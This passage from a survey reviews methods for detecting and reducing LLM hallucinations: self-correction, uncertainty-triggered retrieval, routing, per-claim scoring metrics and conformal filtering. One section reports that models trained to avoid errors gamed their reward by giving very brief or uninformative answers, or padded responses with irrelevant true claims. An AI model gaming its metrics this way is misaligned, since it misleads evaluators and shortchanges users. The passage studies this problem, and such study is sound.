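The two Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because it had about eight correct draft answers for every wrong one. It would have needed to correct about 46% of its wrong answers to offset that loss.

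The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence for self-correction. Only 17% of its first answers were correct, although this model normally solves most GSM8K problems when it writes out its working. The second attempt may mostly have made up for an unusually poor first one.

In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five wordings of the request lowered average accuracy. The wordings that pushed the model harder to change its answer increased breakages more than repairs.

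Revising only some answers can avoid part of the damage. Zhang trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer and its token probabilities, whether to ask for a revision:

| Model and task | First answers | Revise all | Revise selectively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
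| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Selective revision turned a loss into a gain with Qwen2.5-7B, but with Qwen3-Coder-30B it blocked a revision step that would have added almost 28 points. Compared with revising everything, it reduced revision tokens by a median of 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and only 2% on Corr2Cause. Zhang didn't measure delay, and calls the results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on separate data.

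In *chain-of-verification*, a method from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions separately, and then revises the draft. Answering the questions separately makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake from the draft. But without an outside source, the model still can't look up a fact it never learned. The method also needs at least four generation steps, while an ordinary answer needs one.

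*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy generally levels off after one or two rounds of revision. In open-ended answers, later rounds make more and more correct answers wrong, while in multiple-choice tests the model rarely changes a wrong answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead revises several attempts at the same question and takes a vote. This requires many more tokens, but it makes one bad revision less likely to change the final answer.

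Self-correction may also become less useful as models improve, because fewer of their first answers are wrong. That leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that a revision could make wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds the hypothesis that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct.

### Searching when the model is unsure

A search can give the model facts it doesn't know. FLARE, a system that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, searches only when the model seems unsure:

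1. The model drafts the next sentence without searching.
2. If the probability of every token in the draft is at or above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the doubtful words or writes a question about them.
4. The model rewrites the sentence using the documents found, then continues with the next one.

Step 3 keeps a mistake in the draft from misdirecting the search. If the draft includes the false claim that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for the whole sentence might return misleading pages. FLARE can search for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" instead.

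With GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues found that FLARE matched or beat other retrieval methods on four tasks. A later comparison, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to FLARE. It tested 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows accuracy, followed by the average number of model calls and searches per question.

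| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never search | 44.6% (1.0 / 0) | 63.6% (1.0 / 0) | 31.8% (1.0 / 0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1.0 / 1.0) | 61.0% (1.0 / 1.0) | 37.4% (1.0 / 1.0) |
| Search once if token entropy is high | 50.6% (1.7 / 0.7) | 65.0% (1.2 / 0.2) | 37.6% (2.0 / 1.0) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (3.1 / 2.1) | 64.8% (2.1 / 1.4) | 42.4% (3.9 / 2.9) |
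| DRAGIN | 48.0% (4.5 / 2.2) | 66.6% (4.1 / 2.1) | 45.6% (5.8 / 2.9) |
| Rowen | 49.4% (29.5 / 7.2) | 65.6% (28.7 / 7.1) | 44.4% (32.9 / 7.9) |

DRAGIN is similar to FLARE but ignores uncertainty about words such as "the" and writes its queries differently. The version of Rowen shown here, one of three, searches when the model's answers in English and Chinese disagree.

On TriviaQA, searching for every question made the answers worse. Searching only when token entropy was high, about one question in five, gave better results than always or never searching. The gain over never searching was only 1.4 points, which could be chance with 500 questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require combining facts from several pages, the systems that could search repeatedly did clearly better. However, FLARE and DRAGIN needed about two to three times as many model calls as the entropy trigger, and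 Rowen needed 16 times as many.

### Does the detector choose better than chance?

If a triggered check improves accuracy, the check itself may deserve the credit, not the detector. An evaluator can find out by checking the same number of randomly chosen answers. Suppose the check in the 100-answer example has the same repair and breakage rates on all answers, one half and one sixth:

- Checking all 100 answers repairs 20 and breaks 10, which leaves 70 correct.
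- Checking 34 at random leaves about 63 correct on average.
- Checking the 34 flagged answers leaves 73 correct.

Here, checking only the answers the detector flags works better than checking every answer, because most correct answers skip a check that could make them wrong. It also uses about a third of the resources.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models from 2025. The models answered about 2,000 questions from each set, with and without retrieved passages. The passages came either from a small collection prepared for each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. These are the results with five passages, with repair and breakage rates calculated from the published figures:

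| Model, questions and source | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, prepared | 54.1% | 84.1% | 73% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 22% | 35% |

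Whether checking works better than withholding also depends on the quality of the search. With prepared passages, an average TriviaQA answer is 84% likely to be right after the check, so giving it is better than withholding it unless λ is above about 5.3. With the Wikipedia index, an average Natural Questions answer is only 32% likely to be right after the check, so withholding it is better once λ is above about 0.5. Flagged questions are probably harder than average, which would lower both limits.

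How often searching repairs or breaks an answer also limits how much a detector can help. A perfect detector would search only when searching turned a wrong answer into a correct one, so it would never break a correct answer. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that would raise accuracy 13.2 points above always searching Wikipedia, but only 3.7 points above always using the prepared passages. In general, a detector can improve on the better of always searching and never searching by at most the share of questions that searching repairs or the share that it breaks, whichever is smaller.

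Dong and colleagues used an imperfect detector. The model first answered without passages, and the system retrieved passages if the average log-probability of the answer's tokens was low. They compared the detector with the best simple policy, which either used the same number of passages for every question or chose the number at random, with the same limit on the average number of passages per question. The table shows how many points of accuracy the detector gained or lost, first under that limit and then at equal delay.

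| Model, questions and source | Limit 0.5: equal limit | Limit 0.5: equal delay | Limit 2: equal limit | Limit 2: equal delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, prepared | +7.5 | −6.1 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, prepared | +5.4 | −16.2 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
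| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

With a limit of half a passage per question, the detector beat random choice every time. But when compared at equal delay, half of these gains became losses, because the system must write a full draft before deciding whether to search. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a draft took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving five Wikipedia passages and answering from them took 201. To match the speed of always using five passages, the system would have to skip the search for 53% of questions (107 / 201).

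The detector kept its advantage only where it skipped the search for most questions. Even there, the gain for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions depended on lenient grading, which accepts a long answer if it contains the reference answer. When the grader required an exact match, the gain with a limit of two passages shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6, before accounting for delay.

Low confidence was also a poor guide to how many passages to provide. It helped identify questions that would benefit from a first passage, but was little better than chance at choosing between one passage and five. With prepared passages, giving every question two or three worked at least as well as using the detector.

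### Sending difficult questions to a stronger model

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, propose a system that doesn't need a draft to choose which questions to check:

1. The default model reads the question and starts to answer.
2. Meanwhile, a small detector reads the activations for the question from one of the model's middle layers and estimates the chance of a correct answer.
3. If that chance is high enough, the user receives the default model's answer with no added delay.
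4. Otherwise, the system sends the question to a stronger model or a slower process, such as a search.

The detector uses less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, its AUC on TriviaQA was 0.87 given only the question and 0.94 given the answer as well. Deciding to switch takes less time than generating one token, but the user still has to wait for the slower system.

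A detector like this could make triggered search faster. Suppose it adds 27 milliseconds, roughly the time Qwen3-8B needs for one token, and only to questions that need a search. The system would then have to skip only 22% of searches, instead of 53%, to be as fast as one that always uses five Wikipedia passages. This assumes the detector is as good at choosing which questions to search as one that has seen a draft.

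Bhatnagar and colleagues say that routing makes answers more accurate without adding delay, but they report no accuracy, cost or delay for the complete system. They do report that withholding the least confident 20% of answers on TriviaQA raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6% on the remaining answers. These figures imply that the default model had answered about 62% of the withheld questions correctly, so a stronger model would improve on it only by getting more than 62% of them right. The starting accuracy is doubtful, because the paper's dataset statistics list 56.7% for the same model on TriviaQA.

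### Using two detectors in a row

A system can use a sensitive detector to find possible errors and a stricter one to remove false alarms. In the earlier 100-answer example, the detector flags 36 wrong answers and 18 correct ones at the lower threshold. If a second detector confirms 80% of the flags on wrong answers and 20% of those on correct ones, about 29 wrong answers and 4 correct ones remain flagged. The first detector alone, at its original threshold, flagged 28 wrong answers and 6 correct ones. The second detector only has to examine 54 of the 100 answers, so it can be slower.

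HaluGate, which the open-source project vLLM announced in December 2025, works in a similar way. It compares an answer with information the model has already received from a document or software tool. In one example, a tool correctly reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate has four steps:

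1. A classifier decides whether the user's request needs fact-checking at all. A request for a poem doesn't.
2. A detector marks the words in the answer that the tool result doesn't support.
3. Another model compares each marked phrase with the tool result. If the result supports the phrase, HaluGate drops the warning. Otherwise, it labels the phrase as contradicted or unverifiable.
4. Depending on the settings, the system adds a warning, blocks the answer or only records the problem.

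The full check adds a median of 76 milliseconds, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases. vLLM estimates that asking GPT-4 to judge the answer would take two to five seconds. The detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds with a source text of 4,000 tokens, and 365 with one of 16,000.

Step 2 is the weak point because the detector, on its own, misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its warnings are false alarms. Step 3 can remove false alarms but can't recover missed hallucinations, so the complete system misses at least as many. vLLM doesn't report the combined accuracy or the effect on the answers that users receive. HaluGate doesn't repair answers itself, and it can't check an answer if the model received no source.

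### What web search removes and what it leaves

For short factual questions, a strong model with web search leaves few errors for a detector to find. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the ceiling because about 3% of the questions may be faulty. At that accuracy, answering is better on average than withholding unless λ is above about 19. The abstaining version of Llama-3.3-70B described earlier answered only 19% of SimpleQA questions and got half of those wrong. The models differ in much more than search, but the gap shows how much more checking can achieve than withholding when the answer is easy to find online.

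HalluHard is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite its sources. A judging system then searches for each source, reads it and decides whether it supports the claim. For programming, it looks for invented packages and functions instead. These are the hallucination rates for two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning:

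| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus, but the rate rose slightly for its programming answers and for GPT-5.2's legal answers. Both increases are small enough that chance or judging errors could explain them. In a check of about 120 claims, the judging system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

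Search was much better at removing invented sources than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a false or incorrect reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often found the right paper but couldn't open the PDF to check the details. Opus cited more encyclopedias, which may explain its better result.

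Models can also repeat the errors that remain. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later in the conversation.

The models could search throughout these tests, and no detector triggered the searches, so the results don't show whether checking only the doubtful claims would have worked as well. The judging system also sampled at most five claims per response, whatever its length, so if a model made fewer claims when it could search, the hallucination rate wouldn't reflect the lost information.

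## How do the measures change for long answers with many claims?

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one-line answers, so a grader could give each answer a single verdict. A biography or an explanation of a treatment can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. If any error makes the whole text wrong, a text with 19 true claims and one false one gets the same mark as one that is entirely made up. Accepting texts that are mostly right leaves their errors out of the results. Evaluators therefore split long answers into claims and grade each one.

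### Twenty claims

Suppose a model writes a text with 20 claims, 15 true and 5 false. A detector scores each claim separately, with the same 70% recall and 10% false positive rate as in the 100-answer example. The system deletes every flagged claim. These are the average results:

| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Deleted | 1.5 | 3.5 | |
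| Reaching the reader | 13.5 | 1.5 | 90% |

Researchers call the share of true claims *factual precision*, which is different from the precision of the detector's warnings. Here factual precision rises from 75% to 90%. The system deletes 3.5 errors and 1.5 true claims, so deletion is worthwhile if λ is above 0.43.

The result is much worse for a reader who needs a text with no errors, because the detector has to catch all five. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%. To raise it to 90%, recall on each claim would have to be about 98%.

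Withholding the whole text whenever the detector flags a claim is even less practical. With a 10% false positive rate per claim, a text with 20 true claims has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the system would withhold 88% of these fully correct texts. To withhold only 10% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per claim.

The averages in the table don't depend on how the alarms are related, but the 17% and the 88% are correct only if alarms on different claims are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector may give high scores to nearly every claim in a text about an obscure person and to almost none in a text about a celebrity. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in half of the fully correct texts and 18% in the other half. The average rate is still 10%, but the system withholds 66% of these texts instead of 88%. At the extreme, if the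 detector flags either all the true claims in a text or none, the system withholds only 10%. Similarly, if alarms on false claims tend to occur together, the chance of catching all five errors is between 17% and 70%.

An evaluator should count the fully correct texts directly, because their number can't be calculated from the rates per claim alone. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) assumes that claims are independent, but only to work out what an ideal filter would do. Its guarantee doesn't rely on that assumption.

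### How do evaluators score a long text?

The method in *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into short statements with one piece of information each, checks each against a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and computes

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The score for a model is the average over the prompts it responds to.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed source with web search. A language model splits the response into claims, searches Google for evidence on each one and decides whether the results support it. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, the measure that goes with SAFE combines factual precision with a kind of recall, based on how long people prefer such answers to be. If *S* of a text's *T* claims have support, and *K* is the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough, then

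precision = *S* / *T*

recall = *S* / *K*, but at most 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As long as *S* is below *K*, this simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). Here are the scores for the 20-claim text, using the average numbers of claims:

| | Draft | After deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual precision | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1@20 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| F1@64 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Deletion improves the score if *K* is below 30 and worsens it if *K* is higher, so choosing *K* also sets the error penalty, λ. For a draft like this one, using F1@64 is equivalent to setting λ to about 0.22, which is below the 0.43 needed to justify using this detector.

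F1@*K* has no standard value of *K*. *HalluLens* gives results for *K* = 64 and *K* = 178, while *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models for factuality, uses 100. The choice can change a score substantially. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* = 64 but 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku, another model of that generation, had the highest factual precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. These figures imply that its responses were accurate but brief, with roughly 39 supported claims each.

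F1@*K* penalizes a short text but doesn't check which facts the text leaves out. A biography of Marie Curie could reach a perfect score without mentioning radioactivity, as long as it contained enough other facts. Both measures also give every claim the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong publication year. Neither measure checks coherence. If the system deletes a step from a proof, every remaining step may still count as true even though the later ones no longer follow.

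### Can a model score higher by saying less?

Factual precision is as easy to game as selective risk. Keeping only the three safest claims of the 20-claim text would probably raise its precision to 100%, and *FActScore* acknowledges this problem.

Models learn to exploit this if training rewards them for avoiding errors. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trained model drifted towards very brief or uninformative answers. To counter this, the researchers first rewarded answers that a language model, told to ignore accuracy, judged more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge still marked down longer answers for their many hallucinations. The researchers then rewarded the number of claims directly, and accuracy fell to the lowest level of any version they tested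 on three benchmarks.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines three terms in one reward. For a response with *T* claims, of which *S* are true, the first term is a slightly adjusted factual precision, *S* / (*T* + 1). The second is log(1 + *S*), which rewards detail but grows slowly. The third is a bonus if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model. On the first term alone, a response with three true claims out of three scores higher (0.75) than one with 15 out of 20 (0.71). Adding the second term reverses that order if its weight is above about 0.03.

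Rewarding the number of true claims encourages the opposite problem, padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward called FactGRPO, which also depends on the numbers of supported and total claims. The reward rose with the number of claims that were true but didn't address the prompt. For each method that answered at length, about two fifths of the long responses contained such filler. The reward included a term for relevance, but it was too small to make much difference.

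Copying is a third way to score well when a model answers from sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier research on AI search engines in which more precise citations tended to accompany more copied text and answers that people found less useful. A report of higher factual precision should therefore include at least the number of claims per text and some check that the claims answer the question.

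### Delete, make vaguer, hedge or withhold?

Deleting a doubtful claim also discards any parts of it that were right. If the model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, it may still be confident about the year. The system can then keep "born in 1897" and drop the day and month.

The next table compares this with the alternatives for the 20-claim text. In the table, 80% of the flagged false claims become true when made vaguer, a figure invented for the example. A true claim always stays true when made vaguer.

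| Flagged claims | True, in full detail | True, but vaguer | False | Factual precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 15 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| Deleted | 13.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Made vaguer | 13.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 89% |
| Hedged | 15 (1.5 hedged) | 0 | 5 (3.5 hedged) | 75% |

Vaguer wording gives the reader 4.3 more true claims than deletion does, but also 0.7 more false ones. The table leaves out withholding the whole text after any alarm, because this text would get through only about once in 2,000 attempts.

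In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested vaguer wording on real texts. Their system splits a response into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes less and less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a readable text.

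To compare this with deletion at matched coverage, they had to measure how much information a vague claim still contains. They use the number of entries in Wikidata, a public database, that fit the claim:

information = 1 − log(entries that fit) / log(all entries of that type)

Wikidata has about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information. Coverage is the share of the original text's information that remains in the edited text.

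The tests covered GPT-5.2 and four open models from 2025, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The average reduction was 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage reduction, from 11.6 to 7.5 on biographies (areas multiplied by 100). For gpt-oss-120b, the area fell from 60.4 to 44.6, which means that much of what the model kept was still wrong.

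Several other methods produce only one version of the text instead of a whole curve. The table shows how many percentage points higher their share of false claims was than that of vaguer wording at the same coverage, averaged over the five models:

| Method | Biographies | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model to be only as specific as it is sure | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Asking the model to revise its text once | 11.2 | 4.5 |
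| Asking it to revise four times | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Combining five separate texts | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |

The methods differ in coverage, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Vaguer wording also didn't always have the advantage. With gpt-oss-20b, a single revision did slightly better on the other subjects.

The information measure counts every true detail, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, someone who asks for a birthday learns little from "born in the 19th century". In a comparison by Goren and colleagues, people and language models generally preferred the edited texts to the originals, but this doesn't show whether readers prefer a vague claim to a deleted one. The system also leaves false claims unchanged when the model is confident in them. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that use tools, by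 setting how specific each claim may be.

There is much less evidence on hedging. A grader that ignores phrases such as "possibly" gives the hedged text the same score as the draft, although the hedged text warns the reader about 3.5 of the 5 errors. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some of their LoRA adapters made a model hedge without being told to. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match and added that it couldn't confirm this. In another, Llama-3.1-8B cited studies on collagen and then said in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These are anecdotes, and the adapters had only a light constraint against changing the model's behaviour. A similarly light constraint also hurt quality. GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 34% of comparisons.

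### Conformal factuality

A calibrated threshold can limit either the share of false claims or the chance that a text contains any. Goren and colleagues use the first, looser limit. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the second, with the same assumption of exchangeability as for short answers. Their method works by deletion:

1. *Split and score.* The model writes a text, and a language model splits it into claims. The score for a claim is the number of times it also appears in five other texts that the model writes for the same prompt.
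2. *Label.* People check every claim in *n* calibration texts.
3. *Find each text's safe threshold.* This is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from the text, so it lies just above the false claim with the highest score.
4. *Choose one threshold for all texts.* The operator sorts the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable risk.
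5. *Filter.* For a new text, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and joins the rest.

With 99 calibration texts and an α of 20%, the operator takes the 80th-lowest threshold. The new text's safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the calibration thresholds, so the chosen threshold is high enough at least 80% of the time. With fewer than 19 calibration texts, no threshold supports an α of 5%, and the system has to delete everything.

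A guarantee that a text is free of errors is much stronger than high factual precision. After deletion, the 20-claim text had a factual precision of 90% but only a 17% chance of being free of errors. Raising that chance to 80% would require a threshold strict enough to remove each false claim about 96% of the time, and such a threshold usually removes many true claims too.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and making the labels by hand. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions from Google users, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the same gain required deleting only about 10%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the data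 into calibration and test halves, the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is a lot for an operator who can calibrate only once.

### How much text survives?

An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under conformal factuality. At strict targets, empty texts can account for most of the reported reliability.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied conformal filtering to Llama-3.1-8B and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, both of which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. The second to fourth columns are calculated from the published averages.

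| Target | Not empty, every claim supported | Not empty, some claim unsupported | Empty | Claims kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% | 21% | 63% |
| 90% | 43% | 8% | 49% | 36% |
| 95% | 15% | 2% | 83% | 11% |

Per 100 questions, the method at the 95% target counts about 98 answers as fully supported, but 83 of those are blank. The 80% target offers a much better tradeoff. It halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and loses only about three fully supported ones, though many of the rest become shorter. Moving from 80% to 95% removes another 16 answers with an unsupported claim and 47 fully supported ones, so it makes sense only if λ is above about 3.

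Strict targets didn't always remove this many fully supported answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the 95% target removed about 30 flawed answers and 10 fully supported ones per 100 questions, although it kept only 39% of the claims.

Some of the deletions result from the small calibration set. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions for each combination and calibrated on 30 at a time. With 30 texts, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, so a single high-scoring false claim can make the system delete nearly every claim. The score was also crude because it measures how closely a claim resembles a retrieved passage, and a false claim on the right subject can score high. Each model also judged whether its own claims had support, so the results don't show which of the two models is more reliable.

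Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets produced many empty texts. They recommend reporting the share of texts that aren't empty and, among those, the share that are fully correct. They also propose *sufficient correctness*, which measures whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. The other measures don't capture this, since a text can keep nine of ten claims but lose the one the user needed.

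The guarantee also failed in their tests when the new texts differed from the calibration texts. Using open models from 2024 and 2025, they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered claims from another model. The share of fully correct texts could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then removed every claim from far more texts.

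A better score lets the system keep more text at the same target. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to decide whether a source supports a claim matched or beat much larger language models that rated the claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) trains the score to keep more claims. Its method can also vary the target from text to text, so that a doubtful text keeps more of its claims but comes with a weaker guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto tried allowing a fixed share of false claims instead of none, but gained little.

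A single threshold can be too lenient for hard prompts, as it was for short answers, so other refinements try to make the guarantee hold more evenly across prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how strict the threshold needs to be for each prompt. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* provides a separate guarantee for each group of prompts. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with missing steps by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

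### Do detectors for short answers work on long texts?

All these interventions depend on how well the detector separates true claims from false ones, and most research on detectors has used short answers. Obeso and colleagues tested the same detectors on both short and long answers. The table shows AUC, followed by recall at a 10% false positive rate, for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact has general questions that call for long answers, and HealthBench has medical ones that the probes never saw in training.

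| Detector | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 0.84 / 55% | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 / 55% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 / 86% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 / 95% | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% |

Every detector did worse on long texts, but the probes declined less than the two entropy scores and did equally well on the unfamiliar medical questions. TriviaQA was also easier because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which removed the borderline cases.

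With token entropy's recall of 30%, the system would on average delete 1.5 false claims and 1.5 true ones from the 20-claim text. Factual precision would rise only from 75% to 79%, and the chance of deleting all five false claims would be about 0.2%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. The gap remained at every training set size, so more short answers wouldn't close it. Probes trained on long texts transferred much better, with an AUC on short answers less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Long texts are much more expensive to label, though. Labelling one with Claude and web search cost about $0.70, or roughly $5,600 for the 8,000 that Obeso and colleagues generated with each of their two main models.

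Developers may not need new training texts for every model. A probe trained on one model's texts usually had an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal level when it scored another model's texts. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when its training texts came from Llama-3.1-8B.

Self-evaluation detected hallucinations less well in long texts than in short answers. Obeso and colleagues asked each model, in a follow-up question, whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. Training the models specifically for this task helped only slightly. The test left out sentences that mixed supported and fabricated details, which would probably have been harder to judge.

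The probes' figures may also be too optimistic for whole claims, because the probes learned to find fabricated names, dates, citations and similar details. Many errors in long texts falsely connect real things. A model might give the wrong year for a real scientist joining the National Academy of Sciences, or write that a real senator blocked a treaty he supported. Obeso and colleagues' labels include some of these errors but don't cover them systematically, so a system that deletes whole claims may catch fewer than 70% of the false ones.

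## What happens when a detector interrupts a long answer as it is written?

The interventions on long answers described so far wait until the text is finished. A detector that checks the text as it is written can act earlier, and the model then continues from the changed text. A language model bases each new token on all the earlier ones, including its own mistakes. If a biography gives the wrong profession in its first paragraph, later paragraphs may describe a career to match. Correcting the first paragraph could prevent those errors, but a false alarm there could cause new ones. The evaluator therefore has to compare whole texts written with and without interruptions, rather than only count what happened to the flagged claims.

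Errors do tend to follow one another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster", but their ratio is higher partly because they make fewer mistakes overall. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The ratios imply rates of roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was still more reliable even after a mistake.

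Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they share a difficult subject. Chakrabarti compared only texts that contained both kinds of claim, which removes part of this effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the earlier part of models' answers and found that accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, even when the share of earlier statements that were correct stayed the same.

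The first error in a run is the best one to catch, because later ones are harder to detect. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims.

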